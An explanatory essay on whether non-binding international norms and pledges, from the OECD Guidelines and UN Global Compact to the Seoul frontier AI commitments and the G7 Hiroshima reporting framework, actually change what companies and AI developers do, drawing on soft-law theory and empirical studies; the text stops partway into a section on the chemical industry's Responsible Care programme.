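# Do non-binding international norms change what companies and AI developers do?

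## What are non-binding international norms, and what would it mean for one to have force?

Non-binding international norms are guidelines, principles, declarations and pledges that set out what states or companies should do but create no legal duty by themselves. Lawyers usually call them soft law, as opposed to hard law such as treaties and statutes. Such norms have a long history. The OECD (2023), an organisation of mostly wealthy market economies, traces its 1976 guidelines for business to the International Labour Organisation's work in the early twentieth century. Governments have written such norms for artificial intelligence (AI) since 2019, and since 2023 they have also collected pledges directly from frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

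Legal scholars disagree about whether soft law is law. Guzman and Meyer (2010), in *International Soft Law*, quote the international lawyer Prosper Weil, who considers such obligations "simply not law at all". They place soft law on a continuum from fully binding treaties to purely political positions, and include non-binding promises that create expectations about future conduct. A minority of writers instead use the term for vague obligations. It is useful to distinguish vague obligations from non-binding ones, because a treaty can require states to do little more than "cooperate", while a voluntary pledge can specify a test, a limit and a date.

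### Who writes these norms, and for whom

A treaty is an agreement in which states accept duties under international law. Companies are not parties to it, and it normally binds them only once a state passes a domestic law to carry it out. A statute, which a legislature passes, applies to companies directly, and regulators and courts can penalise a company that breaks it.

In a declaration, governments jointly announce aims or principles. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces one in which leaders of ten countries and the European Union affirmed their dedication to cooperation on AI. The February 2026 declaration from the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi had far more endorsers. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) counted 88 countries and international organisations at its adoption,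 and the list published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) has grown to 92. The endorsers "take note of" or "recognize" voluntary platforms and principles on subjects from research infrastructure to energy use, and the text does not instruct companies to do anything.

Guidelines are recommendations, and the ones that matter most for business are those that governments address to companies. Under the OECD Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises, observance by companies is "voluntary and not legally enforceable", but the adhering governments make a binding commitment to further the Guidelines' effectiveness. Each government sets up a National Contact Point, an office that promotes the Guidelines and handles complaints about companies. The Guidelines centre on due diligence, the continuing process by which a company finds, prevents and accounts for the harm it may cause.

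The United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011) cover all states and companies of every size and sector. They create no new obligations in international law, but they restate states' existing duty to protect people against abuses by companies. A UN working group helps with implementation, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights*. No company signs the Guiding Principles or the OECD Guidelines. Companies do join the Global Compact, which the UN began in 2000, and they pledge to follow its ten principles and report on their progress.

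Two AI texts follow the older guidelines closely. Governments adhere to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the source of the OECD AI Principles, but its principles also address "AI actors", meaning anyone with an active role in building, deploying or operating an AI system. The *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, from the G7 group of large industrial democracies, addresses developers directly. The G7 offers its eleven actions as "voluntary guidance" while governments work out more lasting rules. It also tells companies to act in line with the UN Guiding Principles and the OECD Guidelines, so the general business norms carry over into AI.

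A technical standard is a set of requirements or specifications agreed on by experts in a standards body. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI systems, and a company can pay an outside auditor to certify that it meets them. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) classes standards and certifications as soft law, along with codes of conduct and principles. A standard is compulsory only when a statute or contract requires it.

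A company pledge is a promise made by the company itself. The main example in AI is the set of Frontier AI Safety Commitments from the Seoul summit of May 2024 (the Seoul commitments). AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in a database of AI governance documents, lists 16 companies, among them Amazon, Google, OpenAI, Samsung and Zhipu.ai. Each promised to publish a safety framework, a document describing how it will assess severe risks from its models and what it will do when those risks reach set levels, called thresholds. Each also promised "not to develop or deploy" a model at all if it cannot bring the model's risks below the thresholds. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the official page for the pledge, shows that more organisations had joined by February 2025.

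The White House commitments of 2023 have the same form. They are eight voluntary pledges on safety, security and trust that AI companies made to the US government. Because they are national, they are not strictly international norms, but the two kinds are closely related. The developer Inflection AI described the G7 code as building on them in *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct*.

| Instrument | Year | Issuer | Addressee | Content | Follow-up |
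|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises | 1976, latest update 2023 | OECD governments and other adherents | Companies | Responsible conduct across human rights, labour, environment, bribery and other fields | National Contact Points handle complaints |
| Global Compact | 2000 | UN | Companies that join | Ten principles on human rights, labour, environment and corruption | Companies report on progress |
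| UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights | 2011 | United Nations | All states and all companies | States protect human rights, companies respect them, victims have access to remedy | UN working group aids implementation |
| OECD AI Principles | 2019, revised 2023 and 2024 | OECD | Adhering governments and all AI actors | Five principles for trustworthy AI, five recommendations for national policy | Periodic report to the OECD Council |
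| G7 Hiroshima code of conduct | 2023 | G7 | Organisations developing advanced AI | Eleven actions on testing, security, reporting and related matters | Code promises monitoring tools |
| White House commitments (national pledges of the same form) | 2023 | AI companies, to the US government | The companies themselves | Eight pledges on safety, security and trust | No complaint procedure |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | 2023 | International Organization for Standardization and International Electrotechnical Commission | Any organisation that develops or uses AI | Requirements for managing AI systems | Optional certification by outside auditors |
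| Seoul commitments | 2024 | AI companies, with the UK government and South Korea | The companies themselves | Safety frameworks, thresholds, and a promise to withhold models above them | Companies report publicly; no outside enforcement |
| New Delhi declaration | 2026 | Countries and organisations on the list from India's Ministry of External Affairs | The endorsers | Shared aims on access to AI, skills, science, security and energy | None in the text |

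### Four signs of force

A text's legal status is a poor guide to whether people follow it. President Carter signed the second Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty with the Soviet Union in 1979, but the United States never ratified it. President Reagan announced that the United States would keep to its terms as long as the Soviet Union did, and Guzman and Meyer recount that both sides followed them for several years. A norm has practical force, whatever its legal status, to the extent that it changes a company's decisions when following it means giving something up.

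Marlow, an invented company that trains AI models, can illustrate four increasingly demanding signs of such force. An international guideline recommends that developers test each new model for its usefulness to weapon-makers and hold back any model that fails.

First, Marlow cites the guideline, declaring support on its website and again in its annual report. Citing a guideline takes almost no effort, and companies do it for reasons that range from conviction to publicity. A citation is still evidence that someone at the company knows about the norm. Evidence of this kind is common for governments too. When the OECD reviewed its AI Principles in 2024, it concluded that they had become a useful reference in national policymaking. But the OECD was assessing its own text, and a reference in a policy document may have little to do with any actual decision.

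Second, Marlow changes its procedures. It hires four testers and adds a rule to the release checklist that nothing launches without a test report. Marlow now spends money because of the guideline, but the directors might read the report before they decide whether to launch, or the launch manager might file it unread. The second case is ceremonial adoption, in which a company adopts a norm in words or formal structure but doesn't change its practice. Researchers also call this decoupling, because the formal structure no longer affects the work it is supposed to govern. The two cases can look identical from outside, especially in published documents.

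Third, Marlow changes a costly decision. The testers find that a new model gives working advice on growing a dangerous pathogen. The directors postpone the launch by three months and lose a $30 million customer to a rival. The guideline has practical force here if it was the reason for the delay.

The fourth sign is that breaching the norm has consequences. Suppose the directors launch on schedule instead. A hospital group that had copied the guideline's testing clause into its contract with Marlow cancels and recovers its fees. A complaint body might publish a finding against the company, or a regulator might fine it for telling customers that it withholds models that fail. The consequence has to come from the breach itself. Public anger after someone uses the model to cause harm doesn't count, because Marlow would face it even if no guideline existed.

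The third and fourth signs need not appear together. If companies always follow a norm, none are penalized for breaching it, even though fear of a penalty may be why they comply. A norm that everyone ignores and nobody monitors also produces no penalties. The number of penalties is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how often companies breach the norm.

Theory suggests that soft law should influence behavior, though less than hard law does. Guzman and Meyer argue that a state which breaks a promise risks its reputation, retaliation, and the loss of its partners' cooperation, and that these consequences are more severe when the promise is legally binding. States may still prefer soft law, because reputational damage and retaliation hurt the state that breaks its promise more than they benefit the other side. The argument is about states, and companies answer to different audiences,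 but the general point that breaking a promise can hurt whoever breaks it, even without a court, applies to companies too.

A norm also has to be specific enough to break. It is hard to imagine how Marlow could breach the New Delhi declaration, so the third and fourth signs can hardly apply to that text. The Seoul commitments are stricter, since a company that launches a model above its own threshold has clearly broken its word. But the company sets that threshold, with input from governments only "as appropriate", and the signatories reserved the right to change their approaches if they publish their reasons. Nothing in the AGORA copy expressly rules out raising a threshold shortly before a launch, and a developer that did so and explained why could arguably claim to have kept to the wording.

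### Would the company have done it anyway?

If Marlow's insurer had refused to cover the launch before the three-month delay, the directors would have postponed it anyway. The guideline would then have changed nothing, even though the company did exactly what it recommends. Knowing a norm's effect would require knowing the counterfactual, which is what the company would have done without the norm, and nobody can observe that.

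How well a company complies with a norm can therefore differ widely from how much the norm changes what it does. Suppose Marlow tests six of its ten models but would have tested only one without the guideline. A rival tests all ten, as it always has. The rival complies better, but the guideline changed only Marlow's behavior.

The problem is acute where companies help to shape a norm or where its drafters start from what companies already do. Signatories of the Seoul commitments affirm that they will implement "current best practices", including adversarial testing of models, investment in cybersecurity and public reporting of what models can and cannot do. A company that already did these things could keep this part of its promise without changing anything. The same may be true of some of the more demanding parts, since Anthropic published its first safety framework in September 2023, eight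 months before the summit. Norms also overlap. Adversarial testing, protection of unreleased models and labelling of AI-generated content appear in both the Seoul commitments and the G7 code, so even a company that did change its conduct may not have done so because of either one in particular.

Researchers have partial remedies. They can compare a company's conduct before and after it signs, although a new law or a scandal in the same year may explain the change. They can also compare companies that signed with companies that did not, but companies choose whether to sign, and those with good practices have the least to lose by signing. This second comparison can also understate the norm's effect, because if non-signatories copy their competitors, the gap will be small even when the norm has changed the whole industry. The UN Guiding Principles cover every company, so there are no non-signatories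 to compare.

Stronger evidence comes from decisions in which the norm conflicted with the company's commercial interest, particularly when internal records or the order of events show which prevailed. Such cases are few, and one company's decision may not generalise. A measure of force based on them would also largely miss norms that change what many companies do without requiring any of them to give up much. Guzman and Meyer describe situations in which everyone gains from a common rule and cares less about which rule it is, so merely naming one is enough to produce compliance. A shared format for labelling AI-generated images might work like this.

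## How and why do companies take on norms that do not bind them?

Companies usually adopt a norm in stages. A company first signs or announces support for the norm. It may then write a policy, make someone responsible for it, examine its own products, change its contracts and publish a report, but it can stop at any stage. Outsiders can easily see the first stages, which take little effort, but not much of the work that could change a costly decision.

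### From signature to report

The Global Compact, which had about 9,000 participating companies by 2016, shows how little companies may have to do at the first and last stages. According to *United Nations Global Compact* (Orzes, Moretto and colleagues, 2018), a company joined by preparing a letter that committed it to the ten principles. It then had to file a yearly report, called a Communication on Progress, and the Compact delisted any company that failed to do so twice in a row. Delisting depended on whether a company filed its reports, so one with a poor labour record could avoid it by reporting on time.

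The OECD published its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* on 19 February 2026, according to Petterson's *Analysis of the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*. The guidance adapts to AI the six steps that the OECD recommends to business in general: build responsible conduct into policies and management, identify harms, stop or reduce them, track the results, communicate them, and help repair the damage. It covers suppliers of data, chips and finance, companies that build AI systems, and ordinary businesses that use them. Companies do not sign the guidance, so they commit to it by publishing a policy instead.

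The OECD recommends that that policy commit the company to the OECD AI Principles and set risk levels that trigger closer examination. It says senior managers should oversee due diligence on AI, and the board should take responsibility for the company's conduct more broadly. The OECD also suggests writing the policy's goals into staff evaluations. That would probably affect daily work more than a new committee, because it changes what employees are rewarded for, but outsiders can seldom see how a company evaluates its staff.

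Due diligence can begin with a register of the company's AI systems and a short questionnaire that identifies the riskier ones for closer study. If that study finds a problem, the company is expected to do far more. The OECD suggests that a developer that doubts it can safely train a model at the planned size could train a smaller one. It also says a company should stop development and deployment while severe harm is occurring, until it can manage the risk. This advice could change what companies do, but the OECD describes due diligence as "a standard of improvement" and expects effort in proportion to a company's size and the severity of the harm. That flexibility is sensible in a text meant for both start-ups and banks, though it also makes it hard for outsiders to show that a particular company fell short.

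Contracts extend norms to companies that never chose them. The OECD proposes that companies include conditions on responsible conduct in agreements with suppliers, sales partners and users, and suggests that a seller could withhold updates or customer support from a buyer who causes harm. A supplier that accepts such a clause has a legal duty to its customer, even though the guideline behind the clause creates none. A company's ability to impose these conditions is limited by its bargaining power. The OECD acknowledges that so few companies develop general-purpose AI or make advanced chips that their customers may be unable to leave them. A frontier developer can therefore impose conditions on a small data supplier more easily than a hospital can impose them on a frontier developer.

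| Stage | Cost to the company | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Signature or chief executive's letter | An executive's time, and some exposure to later criticism | Whether the company signed |
| Policy statement | Drafting and legal review | The wording, and any later changes to it |
| Assignment of responsibility | Salaries, management time, perhaps slower launches | Published job titles and committee rules, but rarely who prevails in a dispute |
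| Due diligence | Testing and audits, and sometimes a delayed or abandoned product | What the company publishes, unless it admits auditors or an employee speaks out |
| Contract clauses | Negotiation, higher prices, lost suppliers or customers | Standard terms posted online, but seldom negotiated contracts |
| Public report | Staff time, and the risk that someone compares it with events | Whether the report exists, whether it is complete, and whether it fits known facts |

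The guidance leaves each company to decide which risks matter most in its own circumstances. The OECD calls this approach "risk-agnostic" and defends it as a way to keep the text current. OECD Watch, a civil society network whose members lobbied over the text, was disappointed that the guidance did not identify many human and environmental risks, but still considers it useful. Two developers could both follow the guidance while examining quite different dangers, which would make their results hard to compare.

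Much of the guidance also overlaps with law. For each step, the OECD lists related provisions elsewhere, including some in binding statutes such as the European Union's AI Act and South Korea's AI Basic Act. A company that already obeys those statutes can follow parts of the guidance with little extra work.

### The Hiroshima reporting framework

For the G7's Hiroshima code, governments have concentrated on the last stage, the public report. During Italy's presidency in 2024, the G7 asked the OECD to develop a way to monitor how organisations apply the code, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. The resulting questionnaire is based on the code's eleven actions. When it opened in February 2025, thirteen companies had committed to answering it, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor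 application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code*.

The first version had mostly open questions, such as how an organisation tests a system before moving it beyond development. In May 2026 the OECD (2026) launched a second version with a simpler format, partly to attract smaller firms. *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* contains 31 numbered questions in seven sections, and many answers are now tick-boxes. These are easier to compare across companies than written answers, but they give less detail. For example, a developer could tick "internal red teaming", which means having staff attack a system to find its weaknesses, whether the staff spent a month on it or an afternoon.

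Some of the remaining open questions come close to asking what determines whether the norm has practical force. The OECD asks how an organisation defines the thresholds at which severe risks become unreasonable, and a footnote cites the Seoul commitments as one model. An organisation without formal thresholds may describe its decision process instead. Another question asks who has authority to deploy a model, what evidence that person needs and who must sign off. An honest and detailed answer would show whether the launch manager at Marlow, the invented company from earlier, could file the testers' report without reading it. However, none of the 31 questions asks whether an organisation has ever delayed or withheld a model because of what it found. An optional question invites an estimate of the staff time and yearly expense of compliance, which might come close to showing what the norm costs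 a company.

The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* estimates that answering the questionnaire takes about three to four hours, depending on how readily the organisation can gather the information. Most of the work is in carrying out the practices, and an organisation that lacks them can report with about the same effort as one that has them, if it is willing to answer vaguely or falsely.

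The OECD does not assess the substance of the answers or check whether they are true. Under the rules published for the second version's pilot, an organisation attests that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge and renews its report at least every twelve months. OECD staff confirm only that the organisation is based in an eligible country, that it has answered every question and that its links work, though they may privately request more information. Organisations that commit to the code and complete the form appear under a label called the HAIP Brand, which the OECD says is neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance.

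The OECD may remove an organisation from the brand page for giving inaccurate information or acting inconsistently with its report. This is the only penalty the rules provide. The routine checks would not uncover either failing, so a journalist, a rival or a former employee would probably have to find the discrepancy first.

By late November 2026 the OECD's public list contained 25 reports from 2025 and 35 from 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Cohere all filed in 2026, but Meta and xAI do not appear on the list. It also includes the Paris transport operator RATP and a Korean preparatory school, so being listed does not show that an organisation develops the most capable models. Sixteen of the 25 reports from 2025 came from organisations that filed again in 2026.

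Pledges to complete the new questionnaire give a rough measure of how far organisations follow through. At the May 2026 launch more than 50 organisations had pledged to complete it, and the OECD published their names. Six months later, about 20 of them had filed. Amazon, SoftBank and the French developer Mistral AI were among those that had not. None of them had broken a promise, since the OECD accepts reports at any time and had only encouraged filing by 1 September, but the pledge concerned just a few hours of paperwork.

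The first 20 reports contain information that companies did not have to disclose in this form. The OECD's summary of them describes "a cultural shift towards voluntary transparency in AI governance", but 20 volunteers cannot show a shift across an industry, particularly when some of them had already published much of the same material elsewhere.

### Three dimensions of legal hardness

In *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000), the political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal rate norms on three dimensions. Obligation is the degree to which a norm legally binds those it addresses. Precision is how exactly it defines the conduct it requires. Delegation is how far the parties have authorized someone else to interpret the norm, apply it and settle disputes about it. Hard law rates highly on all three, and a norm becomes softer as it weakens on any of them.

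None of these norms binds a company, but they differ in how precise they are and how much they delegate. The OECD Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises delegate real authority, since a National Contact Point can take up a complaint even if the company would rather avoid it. The Seoul commitments are more precise about dangerous models but delegate almost nothing, because signatories set and apply their own thresholds. The Hiroshima code delegates a clerical task to the OECD. The Global Compact combined very general principles with one exact rule, a deadline for reports, and made delisting the penalty for missing it.

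Abbott and Snidal argued that a soft agreement can be useful when governments cannot yet foresee the consequences of a rule, because it lets them start cooperating and learn from experience before they commit themselves. That argument suits AI, where the systems and the methods for testing them change within months. It does not establish that the parties do learn, or that they will harden the agreement once they know more.

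Delegation also affects whether anyone will notice a breach, because someone must have both access to the evidence and a reason to examine it. A company risks little by adopting a vague norm that nobody monitors, which may be one reason companies adopt such norms.

### Rival explanations

Researchers have studied why companies join the Global Compact more than why they adopt any AI norm. Orzes and colleagues reviewed 96 studies, of which 45 had data and the rest were conceptual. They found five kinds of motive: pressure from inside or outside the company, reputation, access to a network, hopes of better commercial performance, and ethical conviction. In one case study, employees' wishes influenced the Danish manufacturer Danfoss's decision to join. In a survey of Spanish companies, both early and late joiners hoped to improve their image.

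De Paula Cidade Miranda (2014), in *The role of institutional pressures in shaping corporate social performance*, used a larger dataset of more than 4,000 listed companies and found that firms were also strongly influenced by what others did. Large companies and those in extractive industries such as mining were more likely to join, which she attributes to closer scrutiny and a need to protect their legitimacy. These findings describe who joins, but they are compatible with several explanations of why, which imply different outcomes after joining.

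The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan gave the classic sceptical account in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977). They argued that organisations adopt the structures their society considers proper because these bring legitimacy and resources, whether or not they help with the work. When such a structure obstructs the work, the organisation keeps it but decouples it from daily practice, and avoids close inspection that would expose the gap. If this account is right, companies will copy one another's policies, display them to important audiences and resist outside evaluation. The imitation that de Paula Cidade Miranda found fits this account well, as does a reporting system in which nobody evaluates the answers. But companies also copy a competitor when they are unsure what to do and think it has found a good answer, so imitation alone does not prove that they adopt policies only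 for show.

Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell refined the idea in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012) by distinguishing two kinds of decoupling. Policy-practice decoupling is another term for ceremonial adoption. In means-ends decoupling, the company follows its policy faithfully, but what it does has little connection with the policy's purpose. Suppose that Marlow's testers examine every model and the directors act on every result, but the tests only measure whether a model repeats published recipes for a pathogen. The real danger is that the model helps an amateur correct failed experiments. Everyone at Marlow could then follow the policy sincerely without protecting anyone from that danger.

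Bromley and Powell argued that means-ends decoupling becomes more common as outside monitoring increases, because companies respond by carrying out the procedures that monitors can count. This is a serious problem for any reporting scheme built around practices. Someone verifying answers to the Hiroshima questionnaire would catch a company that claimed tests it never ran, but would miss one that ran the wrong tests unless they also judged how good the tests were.

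Aseem Prakash and Matthew Potoski treated voluntary programmes as clubs in *The Voluntary Environmentalists* (2006), a study centred on ISO 14001, the international standard for environmental management. Customers and regulators often cannot tell a careful company from a careless one. A programme with a good name helps them do so, and its members share a reputation that outsiders cannot use. The club must offer enough to make companies join, and it must stop members from enjoying the reputation without doing the work, since each scandal damages the name for everyone. Clubs police their members through outside audits, public disclosure and penalties. On this view, the HAIP Brand has disclosure and a mild penalty but no audit, so customers have little reason to treat the label as proof of careful conduct.

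The OECD makes a similar economic argument for adopting its guidance. It says that companies known for responsible practice gain easier access to capital and to demanding customers, and that more business customers now consider AI risk management when they buy. The OECD has an interest in this claim because it promotes the guidance, and it supports the claim with reasoning rather than measurement. It does give one example of investor pressure. From 2022, a coalition of investors approached 44 of 150 technology companies, concentrating on those without public AI principles. The OECD credits this with helping to push 14 more companies to announce principles, for a total of 47. Investors can evidently get companies to publish principles by asking, but a public statement is also the easiest thing for a company to give them.

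John Ruggie, who helped design the Global Compact and later drafted the UN Guiding Principles, was more optimistic. In *The Global Compact as Learning Network* (2001), he explained that the Compact was meant to bring companies together with labour and civil society groups, have them publish what they had tried, and gradually establish what good practice is. It was never meant to be an enforceable code, because governments would not have agreed on one and the UN could not have monitored thousands of companies and their suppliers. This process can work even if a company signs insincerely. A company that signs for publicity may hire someone to write its yearly report, and that person must ask other departments what they do. Employees can quote the policy when they argue with their managers. Over time, people may follow the norm because they think it is right, or because they no longer consider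 the alternative.

The Hiroshima process shows some sign of this. *Reporting Framework*, by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, relays participants' reports of several internal benefits from preparing their answers. This is weak evidence, because the participants chose to take part and their testimony comes through a government that launched the process. But it bears on a possibility the ceremonial account tends to overlook, which is that writing a report can change the people who write it even if no one else reads it.

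Companies may also adopt a norm to prevent a stricter law. Passing a law takes effort from legislators and campaigners, and if an industry voluntarily makes part of the improvement they want, the rest may no longer seem worth the effort. The improvement can be real, though smaller than a law would have required. If this explanation is right, pledges should cluster when legislation looks likely and weaken when the threat recedes. But timing is hard to interpret, because governments tend to ask for pledges when they are considering laws, and legislators can also use a voluntary text as a ready draft. Experiments discussed later test whether such promises reduce public support for regulation.

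A company can have several of these motives at once. Its legal department may hope to avoid a statute while the communications team wants a badge and the engineers believe in the tests. The accounts differ most clearly about monitoring. If the club account is right, members behave better when someone checks on them, whereas Ruggie's account implies that they should improve somewhat even without checks. Meyer and Rowan would expect companies to resist closer checks. Bromley and Powell would expect companies to respond by following procedures more diligently, with uncertain results.

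### When does it pay to comply?

A hypothetical example shows why monitoring matters so much to a club. A signatory gains a reputation worth R as soon as it joins, whether or not it keeps its promise. Keeping the promise costs C. If it breaks the promise, it is caught with probability p and then loses L.

A signatory that complies ends up with R − C. One that shirks can expect R − p × L. Since the reputation appears on both sides, it cancels out, and a company that cares only about money complies if

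p × L ≥ C.

Suppose complying with a norm costs a company $10 million and being caught not complying costs it $60 million. With a 10% chance of detection, the expected loss from not complying is $6 million, so the company doesn't comply. With a 50% chance, the expected loss is $30 million, so it does. Complying becomes cheaper once the chance of detection exceeds one in six, or about 17%.

A company may keep one promise and break another under the same level of monitoring. Suppose it would lose $60 million if caught breaking either promise, and the chance of detection is 20%. The expected loss is $12 million, so the company will carry out a promised $10 million testing programme. It will not keep a promise to postpone a launch if the delay means losing a $30 million customer, unless the chance of detection rises to at least 50%. A good record on inexpensive promises is therefore poor evidence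 of whether a company will keep an expensive one.

Stricter monitoring also keeps some companies from joining. If the reputation is worth only $8 million, a company facing a 10% chance of detection will join and shirk, with an expected gain of $2 million. At a 50% chance, it would lose money whether it complied or shirked, so it stays out. The club then has fewer members, but a larger share of them comply. A body that measures its success by the number of participants will be tempted to leave the checks weak, and one that wants every major developer to join may have to accept weak checks at first.

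The model uses a fixed chance of detection, but companies influence that chance by deciding how much to publish, whether to admit auditors and how to treat employees who raise concerns. A breach can also come to light years later. If the chance of this is 10% in each of five years, the overall chance is about 41%, and the expected loss in the first example rises to almost $25 million. Spending $10 million once to avoid that loss is worthwhile, provided that the company's managers look five years ahead.

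The model also omits those managers. An executive whose bonus depends on this year's launch gains from shirking, while the shareholders bear the loss after the executive has left. An engineer may refuse to sign a false test report even if the company would gain from it. The loss from exposure is also uncertain, because it depends on whether customers, investors and officials care about the norm and can agree that the company broke it. A vague norm lets the company dispute the accusation. If most of its competitors have broken the same promise, the company may lose very little from exposure.

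Finally, the model treats compliance only as an expense. Even without a norm, tests that reveal a flaw before launch can save a developer from an accident that would cost far more than $60 million. If its managers learn this by running the tests, the net cost of compliance falls, and they may continue testing when nobody is checking. The model also leaves out means-ends decoupling, since a company counts as compliant even when its tests miss the real danger.

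## Do companies that sign behave differently from those that do not?

Most of the evidence comes from the Global Compact and from environmental programmes, which have existed long enough for researchers to follow thousands of companies over several years. Signatories do differ from other companies, but it is much harder to tell whether signing caused the difference, because companies choose whether to sign.

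### Why a direct comparison misleads

Self-selection can make a norm look more effective than it is, because companies that already behave well may be the ones that sign. But a company with a bad record may also sign because it needs a better reputation, which makes the norm look useless or even harmful.

Suppose that a group of factories averages six safety violations a year before signing a pledge and five afterwards, while factories that never sign go from three to one over the same period. Someone who compares the two groups after signing, five against one, would conclude that the pledge is harmful, while someone who compares the signatories with their own past would conclude that it prevents one violation a year. The most common remedy, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change among non-signatories from the change among signatories. Signatories improved by one violation and the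 others by two, so the estimated effect of signing is one additional violation a year.

This method removes any lasting difference between the groups and any trend they share. It assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount if nobody had signed. This assumption would be wrong if the factories signed because they had just hired reforming managers, who would have reduced violations anyway, or because their directors knew that a scandal was about to break.

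Researchers who doubt the assumption can look for an instrumental variable, which is something that makes a company more likely to sign but doesn't affect its conduct in any other way. Suppose a mailing about the pledge reached some factories by chance. Of the factories it reached, 30% signed, compared with 10% of the rest, and the factories it reached averaged 0.4 fewer violations. If the mailing reduced violations only by persuading factories to sign, the additional 20% who signed account for the whole difference, and each signature prevents an average of 0.4 ÷ 0.2 = 2 violations. Dividing by 0.2 also multiplies any error by five, so if the mailing contained safety advice that prevented 0.1 violations per factory by itself, the estimate would be too high by 0.5.

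In matching, researchers compare each signatory with non-signatories of similar size, profits or industry. This avoids comparing an oil company with a software firm, but it cannot account for unrecorded traits, such as how much the directors care about safety.

Researchers who use such methods still disagree, sometimes about the same programme. In 33/50, a US government programme that ended in 1995, companies volunteered to cut their toxic releases. A 2013 draft of *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, by Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, lists several evaluations that found the programme effective and several that found it ineffective.

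### The Global Compact

*"Bluewashing" the Firm?* (Berliner and Prakash, 2014) uses all of these methods to study the Global Compact. Critics accuse a company of "bluewashing" when it uses its association with the UN, whose flag is blue, to distract attention from a poor record. The study covers 2,950 publicly traded US companies between 2000 and 2010, with at least four years of data for each. Only 42 of them belonged to the Compact, so the results depend on a small group of members.

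The measures of conduct came from KLD, a rating agency whose analysts recorded each year which items on a list of strengths and concerns applied to a company. Environmental strengths included recycling and pollution-prevention programmes, whether or not they worked. Environmental concerns included hazardous waste, substantial emissions and trouble with regulators. Human rights policies and initiatives could count as a strength, and a major controversy over labour standards in the supply chain counted as a concern.

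Berliner and Prakash treated strengths as cheap, fairly superficial steps and concerns as problems that are expensive to fix. This reading has some independent support. Chatterji, Levine and Toffel (2009), whom they cite, found that a company's KLD environmental concerns were related to its past and future pollution, but its KLD environmental strengths were not.

Companies that later joined already had more strengths and more concerns than other companies. After they joined, both increased further relative to non-members. The table gives the estimated effects of membership in standard deviations, a measure of how widely companies' scores vary. A positive number in the last column means worse conduct.

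| Method | Effect on strengths | Effect on concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Differences-in-differences, all companies | +1.45 | +0.71 |
| The same, with instrumental variables | +5.08 | +3.53 |
| The same, with each member matched to five companies of similar size and profits | +0.96 | +0.49 |
| The same, matched within sectors | +0.89 | +0.36 |

All of these estimates are statistically significant at the 5% level. In the original units, membership added 1.13 strengths and 0.53 concerns per company. Berliner and Prakash conclude that members shirk strategically, taking cheap steps while leaving expensive problems alone. The detection model in the previous section predicts the same pattern, since a company that is seldom checked will keep only its inexpensive promises.

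The evidence that members failed to improve is stronger than the evidence that joining made them worse. Members started with more concerns, which matters if ratings tend to grow in proportion to their starting level. Suppose KLD's analysts found 50% more problems at every company as their information improved. A company with four concerns would gain two and a company with none would gain none, even if membership had no effect. Berliner and Prakash also ran a model of proportional changes, which is less vulnerable to this problem. In that model, membership was associated with about 18% more concerns, with a 95% range from roughly no change to an increase of about 40%, and with no significant change in strengths. They consider this result even less favourable to the Compact, because the superficial gains disappear as well. It is weaker evidence of harm, but none of their models shows a fall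 in concerns.

The instrumental-variable estimates deserve particular caution. Berliner and Prakash used two instruments: the share of US companies in the same industry that had already joined, and the number of members in the same sector in seven other countries. They reason that companies imitate their peers' decisions to join, and that peers' membership has no other plausible effect on a company's conduct. But a campaign against mining companies, for example, could push many of them to join and also lead analysts to record more concerns about the whole industry. Because there are so few members, the method would greatly magnify even a small effect of this kind. It is hard to believe that a programme that asks for a letter and a yearly report caused an increase of 3.5 standard deviations.

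The ratings might also have risen because joining attracted attention. Most companies in the sample had no recorded strengths or concerns, perhaps because nobody had examined them closely. Berliner and Prakash tested for this with a model that separates companies with nothing to report from those that received too little scrutiny. Members' strengths seemed to receive more scrutiny, but their concerns did not. Even after accounting for this, membership predicted more strengths and more concerns. The model could control only for differences between sectors, not for lasting differences between individual companies.

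Berliner and Prakash studied large listed companies in the United States, and say they cannot assume that the results hold for smaller members or those in other countries. The study period is also short, and a company that joined in 2009 contributed only one year of data as a member. Until that year, the Compact delisted a company only after four years without a report. It then cut this to two years, so the study mostly covers members under the laxer rule.

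Other research on the Compact also suggests that members differ from non-members more in their policies than in their practices. Berliner and Prakash describe a study in which Bernhagen and Mitchell (2010) compared about 2,000 of the world's largest companies and found that members were more likely to have internal human rights policies. Hamann and colleagues (2009) examined how the 100 largest companies on the Johannesburg exchange carried out human rights due diligence, and found no effect of membership. Neither study corrected for self-selection, so neither can show what effect joining had.

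### Responsible Care before and after audits

Studies of the US chemical industry depend less on analysts' judgments, because the government requires factories to report their toxic emissions. At the end of the 1980s the industry's trade association created a programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. The industry needed a better reputation after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990.

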